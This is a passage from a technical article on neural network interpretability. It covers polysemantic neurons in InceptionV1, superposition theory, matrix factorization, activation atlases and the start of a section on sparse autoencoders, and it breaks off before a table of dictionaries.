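*Zoom In* argues that the neuron responds to cats and cars separately, not to something they have in common. Two headlights and a grille look a bit like a face, but the visualizations showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a pattern halfway between them. A resemblance to faces also wouldn't explain the response to cat legs. This is reasonable evidence, although the diversity term pushes the images apart and so favors separate-looking cases. A more direct test would be to measure the neuron's response to simple drawings of face-like patterns without fur or metal, much as Cammarata and his colleagues did with curves.

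In other networks, the seemingly unrelated things a neuron responds to may share a hidden common factor. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that research on language models has overlooked cases where inputs that seem to express several concepts all contain the same word. For example, a neuron that responds to texts about rivers and texts about money may just be responding to the word "bank".

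### A detector that unites related cases

A neuron can respond to several different-looking things without being polysemantic. One dog-head detector in InceptionV1 responds to heads facing either left or right. Olah and colleagues call a neuron multifaceted if it responds to several cases, and also polysemantic if those cases are unrelated.

The dog-head detector adds together the two mirrored, mutually inhibiting pathways described earlier, a pattern that the researchers call "unioning over cases". In a simplified version, let *L* be the evidence for a head facing left and *R* the evidence for one facing right:

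response = max(0, *L* − *R*) + max(0, *R* − *L*)

A clear left-facing head with *L* = 5 and *R* = 1 gives a response of 4, and so does its mirror image. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout might have *L* = *R* = 5, which gives 0. A neuron that added *L* and *R* would respond more to the jumble than to the head.

The positions of the weights support this account. Some intermediate neurons detect a head with a neck, and respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the regions that excite the detector extend from the center in different directions for the two kinds of head, so the snouts end up at the same point. The real circuit is less tidy than the formula because parts of heads also influence the later detectors without going through either pathway.

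### Telling the two kinds apart

Researchers can try to separate a neuron's meanings by grouping the images that excite it most. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) did this for a neuron that responded to apples, sports and net-like patterns, and found two clusters. It found only one cluster for a neuron that responded to many kinds of elliptical shape.

Another approach is to check whether a neuron's unrelated responses come from different parts of the network. *PURE* (2024) calculates how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the response to each top image, then groups images with similar contributions and treats each group as a "virtual neuron". *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes weights until only those needed for one category of image remain. The subcircuits for a polysemantic neuron's two categories seemed to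 share computations in the first layer, but their visualizations were clearly different.

Neither approach can determine whether the things a neuron responds to are related. The dog-head detector has separate pathways for its two cases, so a method that splits neurons by pathway should split it too. The pruning study also divided a circle detector into subcircuits for simpler parts, but that doesn't make the detector polysemantic.

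A better test is how later layers use the neuron. Dog heads facing left and right are evidence for the same breeds, so a later neuron can use the dog-head detector's output directly. Cat faces and car fronts are evidence for different classes, so a later neuron has to combine 4e:55 with other neurons to distinguish them. This test depends less on our own sense of what belongs together, but it is hard to carry out if the later neurons are also polysemantic.

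### One weight, 25 relations

Olah and colleagues explain that neurons with several meanings make circuits harder to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 relations, which researchers can't consider individually.

Suppose that 4e:55 has a weight of 2 into a later neuron that responds to cats and bicycles. The weight makes sense for cats, but it also means that cars excite the later neuron. Training may have produced the weight because it helps with cats, with other neurons cancelling the effect of cars. We can't tell this from the weight alone. If we add another layer and each neuron has five meanings, a single path involves 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 relations.

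The count also weakens the argument from sensible weights. When a car detector takes input from wheels below and windows above, the match is striking because there is only one relation to check. With 25 relations, at least one will often seem sensible by chance. If each independently had a 10% chance of seeming sensible, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 93%.

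Researchers can still study each case separately, using images of only cats or only cars. But their analysis then depends on the images they choose, which reading the weights was supposed to avoid. According to Bozoukov, the number of polysemantic neurons limited early work on circuits in InceptionV1's later layers. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into one with pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that learned dictionaries have since split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons.

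### A car stored in dog detectors

The strongest clue to why such neurons form comes from another circuit in *Zoom In*. In this circuit, 4c:447, the neuron that detects cars from their wheels and windows, feeds into several neurons in the next layer, mixed4d, that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than into a dedicated car detector. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition. The group's 2019 activation atlas had also shown detectors with two uses.

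"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" infers that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, so this can only mean that the network mixed cars with dogs even though a pure car detector was possible. The circuit supports that reading, because mixed4c contains a pure car detector, which it would not if the network were unable to tell cars from dogs.

Olah and colleagues believe that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks, and that it does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. The circuit alone doesn't establish this purpose. Mixed4d has slightly more neurons than mixed4c, so a shortage of neurons would have to come from a larger number of features in mixed4d, which nobody had counted. The dog neurons might also have started with random weights from the car detector, and training might have left them in place because they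 did no harm. Under either explanation, we would find cars mixed with something that rarely appears beside them.

InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a block, so anything later layers use from the car detector has to pass through mixed4d. It would help to know whether these layers combine the dog neurons to detect cars. If they do, the mixing is at least useful, but if they get their information about cars from other neurons, it may be a leftover.

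### Five features in four neurons

For example, suppose that four neurons each detect a different breed of dog. Each outputs 1 when that breed is present and 0.5 when there is a car. A later neuron could recover the car by adding the four outputs, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU.

| Image patch | Four dog neurons | Car reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
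| One dog | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two dogs of different breeds | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One dog and one car | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The car reading is correct for a single car or a single dog, but two dogs give the later neuron the same input as a car. The scheme therefore needs features that rarely occur together, including different dog breeds as well as dogs and cars. If each breed appears independently in 1% of patches, two or more appear together in only about 0.06%. If each appears in 20% of patches, two or more appear together in 18%, which makes the car reading nearly useless.

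A dog is easier to recover. A later neuron can take the output of one dog neuron and subtract the average of the other three. It then outputs 1 for that dog, 0 for a car, and 1 for the dog and car together. If a dog of another breed is also present, it still outputs 0.67. This fits the original explanation, in which the important thing was to recover the dog accurately.

Spreading the car across more neurons reduces the confusion. If 100 dog neurons each output 0.1 for a car, then multiplying every output by 0.1 and adding the results gives 1 for a car and 0.1 for a dog, so ten different dogs would have to appear at once to match a car. Geometrically, the direction for cars is nearly perpendicular to the direction for each dog. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

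### The formal account of 2022

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, where they knew all the features in advance. In the simplest case, the network had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them:

*h* = *W x*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup> *h* + *b*)

Here *x* lists the values of the five features, *W* is a table of weights whose five columns are the features' directions, and *b* is a list of constants. *W*<sup>T</sup> is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, so multiplying it by *h* gives how far *h* lies along each feature's direction.

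When features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

In the pentagon arrangement, features interfere with each other's readings. If the directions have length 1, a feature with a value of 1 adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbors and −0.81 to the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and adding a constant of −0.31 removes the small positive ones, but it also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. If two features that aren't neighbors occur together, however, both of their readings fall to 0, and the absent feature between them gets a reading of 0.31.

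*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyzes how a network divides its limited space. A feature's capacity is the share of a dimension that it gets:

*C*<sub>i</sub> = ‖*w*<sub>i</sub>‖<sup>4</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> (*w*<sub>i</sub> · *w*<sub>j</sub>)²

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the pentagon has 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the five together use up the two available dimensions. Features with similar importance were more likely to share. In one toy model, for some kinds of data, the most important features got a whole dimension, the least important got none, and those in between got a fraction. Something similar could happen in InceptionV1, whose classes include far more dogs than cars. Nobody has measured importance in this sense for mixed4d.

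The pentagon network applies ReLU only after reconstruction, so the axes of its hidden layer have no special status and it makes little sense to ask whether a neuron there is polysemantic. In an experiment closer to InceptionV1, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ReLU in its hidden layer to output the absolute value of each feature. Computing these separately would take two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When features were rare, the trained network shared neurons between them, and some neurons inhibited outputs that others had wrongly excited. This shows that a network can compute with shared neurons as well as store features in them.

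In this theory, ReLU makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, and superposition makes them less likely to. Elhage and colleagues could produce both pure and polysemantic neurons in their toy models, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The meaning of "superposition" also changed. In 2020 it meant spreading a feature over neurons that also do other things, as the researchers saw in the car circuit. In 2022 it meant that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which the car circuit only suggests.

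### Mixing by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. Because the initial weights are random, one neuron may happen to be the best match for two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both matches.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary post, explains this with a toy network and a penalty on activations. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights by the same amount. For example, if weights grow by 20% per step and the penalty subtracts 0.08, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.52, but a weight of 0.3 falls to 0.28. The largest weight keeps growing until one neuron represents the whole feature.

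With *n* features and *m* neurons, the chance that two given features start with the same best neuron is 1/*m*. The expected number of such pairs is therefore

*n*(*n* − 1) / (2*m*)

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this gives about five pairs. Roughly half of them should become polysemantic neurons in the toy network, and the researchers' experiments matched this prediction fairly well. Collisions become rare only when *m* is much larger than *n*<sup>2</sup>, even though superposition is unnecessary once *m* equals *n*.

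The two features in the toy network can share a neuron without interfering with each other because one makes its activation positive and the other makes it negative. In InceptionV1, ReLU prevents negative activations, so 4e:55 can't represent cats and cars this way. The researchers suggest that features could also share a neuron if they never occur in the same context. This explanation fits cats and cars better, but the experiments in the post don't test it.

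A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the training data never contained two features at once, and predicted that polysemantic neurons would be much less common if features could occur together. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that this was worth testing.

### Which explanation fits InceptionV1?

The accidental account seems to fit 4e:55 better than the car circuit. It predicts that each feature ends up in a single neuron, possibly shared with another feature, but the car feature is spread over several neurons, as superposition predicts. A looser version, in which training leaves harmless random weights in place, could still explain the spread.

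Features might also be spread over several neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If two features point halfway between the axes of two neurons, for example, both neurons respond to both features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists this among several possible causes of polysemantic neurons, though its working hypothesis is limited capacity. ReLU makes the halfway arrangement less likely in InceptionV1.

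Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, conclude that polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition, and that nobody has measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained network. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Kong and others, who split neurons into several with fewer connections each, without changing the total number of nonzero weights. On simple logical tasks, neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy improved. Splitting also improved some convolutional networks. This suggests that making features share neurons hurts performance. But splitting the connections at random worked nearly as well, so the gain didn't depend on knowing which features to separate.

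*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents superposition as a likely explanation, provided that features are rare and the network can work despite some confusion between them. It adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. If so, the neurons for a network's most common features should tend to be easier to interpret, and it would be useful to test this in InceptionV1.

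*Neurons Speak in Ranges* points out that a neuron with several meanings doesn't fit the practice of giving each neuron one label. The paper found that the 30% of GPT-2's neurons most active for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% most active for negative ones. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%. But positive and negative reviews have much in common, so some of the shared neurons may respond to film reviews in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls polysemanticity "a pervasive challenge" even in current models.

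### How many neurons are polysemantic?

The Distill articles never estimate how many of InceptionV1's neurons are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues write only that networks "often" contain them. Olah did estimate how many neurons the group understood, but the number of polysemantic neurons can't be worked out from that, because a neuron they didn't understand could still respond to only one thing. Elhage and colleagues thought that clean neurons were common in the early layers of InceptionV1 and rare in large language models, but gave no numbers.

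Any count of neurons that respond to unrelated things would depend on how strong a response must be to count and which things we consider related. Researchers could set both rules in advance and apply them to a random sample of neurons. Even 100 neurons would be enough to estimate the share that respond to unrelated things to within about ten percentage points, if the people judging them agreed.

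## Groups of neurons: matrix factorization and activation atlases

Later layers have to combine 4e:55 with other neurons to tell a cat from a car, so it makes sense to study neurons together as well as singly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) and *Zoom In* (2020) both concentrated on single neurons, but in the years between, Olah and several of the same researchers published two articles about InceptionV1 that used larger units. In 2018 they grouped neurons, and in 2019 they mapped whole activation vectors.

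### Semantic dictionaries

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) starts with single neurons. Google's announcement of the article points out that a statement like "neuron 538 fired a little bit" doesn't help even an expert. A semantic dictionary replaces each neuron's number with its visualization and sorts the neurons by activation, so the reader sees a picture of a floppy ear near the top of the list.

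Olah and his co-authors preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy ear detectors that seem to differ in the length and droop of the ears and in what surrounds them, and labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. The dictionary only works if a neuron means much the same thing in every image and its visualization shows that meaning. Whether this holds was one of the researchers' two main worries about their displays. The other was whether they could trust attribution, the methods that estimate how much each part of a network contributed to its output.

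The larger practical problem was the number of activations to read. For one photograph, mixed4d produces 528 activations at each of 196 positions, or 103,488 numbers. Adding up each neuron's activations over all positions leaves 528 numbers, which can show that a floppy ear detector fired but not where. Treating each position as a unit keeps the location but mixes together everything the network detected there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that even a few hundred neurons can overwhelm a reader, and that checking all those with a slight effect on the output would take hours. The researchers wanted a "human scale" summary that kept both what the network detected and where.

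### Splitting an image into groups

They produced one with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), the method that the high-low frequency researchers later applied to weights. First they flattened the cube of activations into a table *A* with one row for each position and one column for each neuron. They then looked for two smaller tables, *W* and *H*, with no negative entries, such that

*A* ≈ *W H*

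*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) traces non-negative matrix factorization to a 1994 paper by Paatero and Tapper. Lee and Seung showed in 1999 that it can find interpretable features in pictures of faces.

Suppose a layer has only three neurons, and a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn gives these activations at three positions:

| Position | Floppy ear neuron | Curly fur neuron | Grass neuron |
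|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the head | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The ear neuron is always twice as active as the fur neuron, so two groups are enough to reproduce the table exactly. The rows of *H* describe the dog group, (2, 1, 0), and the lawn group, (0, 0, 3). The rows of *W* give the amount of each group at each position, which is (1, 0) for the side of the head, (2, 0) for the ear and (0, 1) for the lawn. For example, the activations at the ear are 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 3) = (4, 2, 0).

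Each group has a row of *H* and a column of *W*. The row is a direction in activation space, which a researcher can visualize just as they would a neuron. The column, arranged back into the grid of positions, shows where in the photograph that combination of neurons was active. A reader sees a few colored regions over the photograph, each with a picture beside it. Six groups in mixed4d take 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488, and the reader only has to look at six maps and six pictures.

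Real activations don't divide up so neatly, so a program searches for the *W* and *H* that make the squared differences between *A* and *W H* as small as possible. A standard procedure starts with random positive numbers and repeatedly updates every entry of *H*:

*H*<sub>kc</sub> ← *H*<sub>kc</sub> × (*W*<sup>T</sup>*A*)<sub>kc</sub> / (*W*<sup>T</sup>*W H*)<sub>kc</sub>

Here *k* is the group and *c* is the neuron. The fraction is above 1 where the current groups predict too little activity and below 1 where they predict too much. The program updates *W* in the same way and alternates between the two updates. Multiplying by a positive fraction can't make an entry negative.

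### Why the numbers can't be negative

ReLU makes InceptionV1's activations non-negative, so it is natural to describe them as a sum of non-negative parts, in which no group of neurons can cancel activity added by another.

The constraint also narrows down the possible answers. If *M* is any table with an inverse, then

*W H* = (*W M*<sup>−1</sup>)(*M H*)

so without the constraint there are unlimited pairs of tables that fit equally well. For the spaniel, the groups (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3) also reproduce the three rows exactly. Half of each gives the side of the head, all of each gives the ear, and half their difference gives the lawn. But these groups mix dog with lawn, and the lawn appears only because the dog parts cancel. If negative numbers are not allowed, the dog group and the lawn group are the only two that work, apart from rescaling. In a real layer, the constraint usually narrows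 the choice without leaving just one answer.

Olah and his co-authors acknowledge that non-negative groups represent the activations less efficiently than unconstrained ones would. They chose non-negative groups because, in their experience, these seemed more independent and more meaningful, but they didn't report a test of this.

### What to factorize

Researchers can apply the same procedure to other tables of the same shape. The groups found by factorizing activations summarize what the network detected. Those from gradients (how fast the score for a class would rise if each activation rose) summarize what would change the network's answer, and those from attributions (here, activations multiplied by gradients) summarize what led to its current answer.

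The groups can differ a lot. Suppose that in the spaniel example, a floppy ear raises the score for "Labrador retriever", curly fur lowers it, and grass has no effect, so the gradient is (1, −1, 0) at every position. The gradient table then has a single pattern, equally strong on the dog and on the lawn, because an ear would raise the score wherever it appeared. The attributions are (2, −1, 0) and (4, −2, 0) on the dog and (0, 0, 0) on the lawn. Factorizing activations put ear and fur in one group, but they have opposite effects on this class.

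Attributions can be negative, so NMF can't factorize them directly. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues put the positive and negative parts in separate rows and factorize the longer table. In the example, this gives one group for the ear neuron and another for the fur neuron. The grouping of neurons therefore depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

After grouping the neurons, a researcher can estimate each group's effect on a class by multiplying the group's share of every activation by the gradient and summing the results. When mixed4d was divided into six groups for a photograph of a dog and a cat, two of the groups each raised the score for "Labrador retriever" by an estimated 3.7 and slightly lowered the score for "tiger cat".

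The program computes each layer's groups separately, so groups from different layers may not fit together. To connect them, Olah and his co-authors split each activation in the earlier layer into several entries, one for each group in the later layer, in proportion to the size of its attribution to that group. For example, an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups becomes 4 and 2. The factorization then tends to separate a neuron's activity according to which later groups it serves. This is a sensible way to treat a neuron with two uses, but the researchers weren't confident in the details and expected something better to replace them.

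### From one image to many

Each group in the 2018 article is specific to one photograph, and the researchers warn that reusing the groups on another photograph would not be effective. In the spaniel photograph, ear and curly fur always occur together in the same ratio. That ratio would not hold in a photograph with a Labrador and a sheep, so the dog group would describe neither animal well.

This limit makes the groups hard to use in circuits. The weights between two layers are the same for every photograph, so explaining what they do requires units that also stay the same. Neurons do, which may help explain why the Circuits thread returned to them.

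Factorizing many images together removes part of the problem. The table has a row for each position in each image, but its columns are still the layer's neurons, so all the images share one list of groups while each keeps its own maps. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and his colleagues factorized many photographs of butterflies together to find neurons that respond to butterflies in general. They could then use the resulting group to locate butterflies in other images, and they combined it with the curve detectors to trace a butterfly's outline automatically.

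*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied joint factorization to a chess program to see what structure its activations had without first choosing which chess concepts to look for. Each layer has 256 neurons computed at each of the 64 squares, and the researchers reduced them to 36 groups per block of layers, or 720 groups in all.

Shared groups still depend on the images used to build the table. A butterfly group shows which neurons tend to be active together on butterflies, but those neurons may not be active together on photographs of stained glass.

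### Are the groups real?

The 2018 article mostly treats groups as a way to display information. It calls how to divide the cube "an important interface decision" and suggests that the purpose of the display should guide it. But the researchers also gave an empirical reason to expect good groups, namely that many neurons and positions are highly correlated and "most useful to think of as one unit". These correlations describe how the network responds to an image. Further evidence is needed to show that a group also functions as a unit within the network.

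One reason for doubt is that the researcher chooses the number of groups. If we allow three groups for the spaniel, the ear, fur and grass neurons can each form their own group, and the factorization reproduces the activations exactly. The same activations therefore support treating ear and fur as one unit or as two.

The groups also depend on the method used to find them. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats NMF, principal component analysis and k-means clustering as the same problem with different constraints, and *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) adds sparse autoencoders to the list. Under NMF, a position with an ear against some grass, (4, 2, 3), is two parts dog group and one part lawn group, but k-means assigns each position to exactly one group. Principal component analysis allows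 negative amounts and reproduces the activations better than NMF does. People tend to find the NMF groups easier to interpret, which is a good reason to display them but doesn't mean they are the parts the network uses.

Removing a group from the network is a stronger test. Hilton and colleagues did this with a network that plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to jump over enemies and circular saws to reach a coin. They took a few thousand images from the game, calculated how much each activation in one layer contributed to the network's prediction of success, and factorized the results. One of the groups seemed to detect saws. If *v* is the group's direction and *a* an activation vector, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

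*a* − ((*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

instead of *a*. This takes away whatever part of the activation vector points along *v* and leaves the rest alone.

| Version of the game | Levels lost to saws |
|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% |
| Saw group removed | 12.76% |
| Original network, saws made invisible | 32.20% |

Losses from other causes hardly changed, so the group carried information about saws that the network used. It wasn't the only source, because the edited network still did much better than one that couldn't see saws at all. Removing a group for enemies moving left also raised losses to those enemies, from 0.16% to 4.69%.

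This is the best evidence here that a group can be more than a convenience, but it is weak evidence for groups over neurons. Hilton and colleagues found that their directions were nearly "one-hot", with almost all the weight on a single neuron, so removing the saw group was close to setting one neuron to zero. The layer had only 32 neurons, and a larger network might spread each feature over more neurons. In the ResNet50 and VGG16 study by Colin and colleagues, for example, NMF found directions that were far from single neurons.

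A single group can also respond to unrelated things. The direction that detected coins also responded strongly to part of the game's speed display in the top left corner. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so the network could probably tell the two apart by position, but someone reading the group's label could not.

### A map of a million activations

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter et al., 2019) uses the whole activation vector as its unit, rather than a single neuron or a group of neurons. It compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet. Letters can spell every English word, but a list of common words tells us much more about what people write in English than a list of letters does. Carter and his colleagues similarly wanted to show the combinations of neurons that often occur. The analogy slightly understates what a single neuron can mean,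 since a curve detector, unlike a letter, has meaning by itself.

An activation atlas doesn't use matrix factorization. The researchers made one as follows:

1. Run a million photographs from ImageNet through InceptionV1 and take the activation vector at one random position in each.
2. Lay out the million vectors on a flat map with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
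3. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Make a visualization of each average and put it in its cell.

For mixed4c, this turns a million lists of 512 numbers into a map with recognizable regions. Animal heads are at the top left. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which gradually changes to beaches and water. Printed text and people are on the other side of the map, and round fruit is in between, arranged largely by color. The researchers labeled each cell with the class its average vector most supports, using the same gradient-based estimate as in 2018.

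The visualizations needed a change to the usual method. To visualize a direction *v*, a program normally searches for an image whose activation vector *h* makes *h* · *v* as large as possible. Carter and his colleagues used

(*h* · *v*)<sup>*n*+1</sup> / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)<sup>*n*</sup>

which is *h* · *v* multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations of (20, 0) scores 12 on the ordinary measure, and one with activations of (6, 8) scores only 10, although it has exactly the right balance between the two neurons. With *n* = 4, the unbalanced image drops to 12 × 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.6, and the balanced one stays at 10. The change matters for an atlas because each cell represents a combination, and an image that greatly excites one of its neurons would misrepresent it. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*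 (2019), which reused the method, also used a fourth power, and set a minimum of 0.1 for the part that depends on the angle.

Activation atlases of several layers show the network combining concepts. In mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate parts of the atlas, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, a cell shows the two together. In mixed4d, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network needs the water to distinguish a fireboat from a streetcar.

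### The baseball and the shark

The researchers also made atlases that contrast two classes, placing each vector according to how much more it supported one class than the other. In the atlas comparing "great white shark" with "grey whale", they noticed something that looked like a baseball on the shark side. They guessed that the network was using the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark.

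This led to a prediction, which they tested by pasting a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network's answer changed to "great white shark". When they made the baseball bigger, the answer changed again, to "baseball".

They repeated the test with ten different patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. On average, a patch changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs. With the best of the four corners and the most effective size, this rose to about 1 in 2, although each patch then had several chances to succeed. The researchers also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pictures did more than cover up the original animal. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that noodles in the corner of a photograph of a frying pan changed the network's answer to "wok" 45% of the time, and that some other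 patches worked as often as 93% of the time.

The patch test is more persuasive than the map, because a person used the map to predict how the network would respond to new images, and the prediction could have failed. But the test is a limited measure of the map's reliability. The researchers chose the comparisons, and they acknowledge that many don't suggest a patch that works. A computer can also design far more effective patches without any map.

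Carter and his colleagues called detectors like the one for stitching and teeth "multi-use", because they respond to different things that look alike. Another seemed to respond both to steam locomotives and to a scuba diver's air tanks, which are round, shiny and metallic. A polysemantic neuron like 4e:55 is different, because it responds to cat legs and cars, which don't look alike. One could even say the stitching detector has a single meaning, such as red marks on a pale curved surface. Carter (2019) nevertheless described the shark and the baseball on Google's research blog as a misunderstanding by the model. Even if the detector responds consistently, the network misclassifies the image based on its output.

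The mistake involving noodles is of a different kind. Noodles don't look like a wok, but the researchers suspected that the training photographs contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. A detector that responded only to noodles would lead to the same mistake.

None of these tests shows which unit is responsible. The "detector" on the map is the average of many activation vectors, each with hundreds of entries. The patch would work whether the response to stitching came from one neuron or from thirty.

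### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can only show combinations that occur in the sample. Carter and his colleagues noticed that the people in their visualizations had fairly uniform skin color, and suspected that this reflected the training photographs. They usually sampled a million vectors, but found that 100,000 were often sufficient.

A different layout program, or different options for UMAP, can also move everything around on the map. The size of the grid cells decides which vectors the program averages, and the average can be a combination that no photograph produced. If half the vectors in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), the average is (2, 2). Readers also can't line up the maps of two layers, or of two similar networks, with each other.

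Carter and his colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering methods, which seem a more principled way to decide what to average, but judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret. They kept the grid partly because it lets a reader zoom in, so the cells of an atlas are more clearly a convenience of display than NMF groups are. *TopoAct* (2019) does use clusters. It averages 300,000 activation vectors within them and connects related clusters in a graph, so that a reader can follow how one kind of activation turns into another.

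Most importantly, an atlas loses what the researchers call compositional structure. If we ignore the neuron that didn't matter in the three-neuron layer described earlier, the activations for the zebra, orange and tiger are (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). An atlas would show three pictures in three places, but not that the tiger combines the zebra's stripes with the orange's color. NMF with two groups would find stripes and orange color separately and describe the tiger as one part of each. Unlike an atlas, which maps only sampled combinations, a list of parts also lets us think about combinations nobody has sampled, such as an orange zebra.

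Neurons are also a list of parts, so this is a reason to return to them and to look for better parts. Carter and his colleagues vaguely suspected that "clever use of matrix factorization" might help, but they didn't yet know how.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) used an atlas to map the different ways in which photographs excite and inhibit one feature at a time, including the neuron 3b:9. A visualization suggests that smooth, low-frequency images inhibit 3b:9 most. But ReLU would turn a strongly negative value into zero anyway, so the paper argues that the inhibition serves to keep the neuron's response to such images moderate. The atlas helps because it shows photographs that excite and inhibit the neuron at once, which a visualization of either extreme leaves out.

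### Factorizing language models

Researchers have recently returned to factorization to study language models, whose activations can be negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that most of this work uses semi-non-negative factorization, in which the weights on neurons can have either sign but the amount of each group can't be negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, keeping only the largest weights so that each group contained relatively few neurons. Amplifying a group moved the model's text toward the group's concept more reliably than using directions from sparse autoencoders. The groups they found for the days of the week shared a core of neurons. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large made the names of all seven days more likely, while amplifying the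 neurons found only in one day's group favored that day and usually made the others less likely. The core neurons therefore aren't specific to any one day, and studying one of them alone wouldn't show how the model distinguishes between days. Shafran and colleagues relied mainly on another language model to score the results. They also tested fewer than 500 groups at a time, so it is unclear whether the method works with the thousands that a whole layer might need.

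## What sparse autoencoders found in the same layers

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer using more directions than the layer has neurons, whereas matrix factorization usually uses fewer groups than neurons. In 2024, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, whose neurons Olah and his co-authors had sorted one by one in 2020. Her paper, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, also repeats the test with drawn curves, so we can compare the autoencoders' units with the original neurons.

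### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce a layer's activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary.

1. The encoder calculates a number for each direction. It takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations, adds a constant and applies ReLU.
2. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results.

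In symbols,

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub> *x* + *b*<sub>e</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub> *f*(*x*) + *b*<sub>d</sub>

The columns of *W*<sub>d</sub> are the directions *d*<sub>i</sub>, and *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the activation of feature *i*. A researcher can study a feature the same way as a neuron, by making visualizations or finding photographs that activate it.

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

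loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) ‖*d*<sub>i</sub>‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on active features, weighted by *λ*. The penalty includes the length of each feature's direction because the autoencoder could otherwise halve the penalty without changing its output, by halving its activations and doubling the lengths of its directions.

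Suppose a layer has three neurons. P responds to curves facing up or left, Q only to curves facing up, and R only to curves facing left. An upward curve gives (3, 4, 0) and a leftward curve gives (3, 0, 4). A dictionary with one direction for each neuron can reproduce both vectors, but its activations add up to 3 + 4 = 7 for each. A dictionary with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) reproduces each vector with a single activation of 5. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the second dictionary, which has one feature for each kind of curve and includes P in both.

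The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly too weak. If the first feature has activation *f*, the loss for the upward curve is (5 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest at *f* = 5 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 1, the activation is 4.5 instead of 5.

Nothing in the loss rewards features that people can understand. Researchers have to check that separately.

### The five dictionaries

Gorton trained one autoencoder for each layer. In the table, the last column is the product of the two before it.

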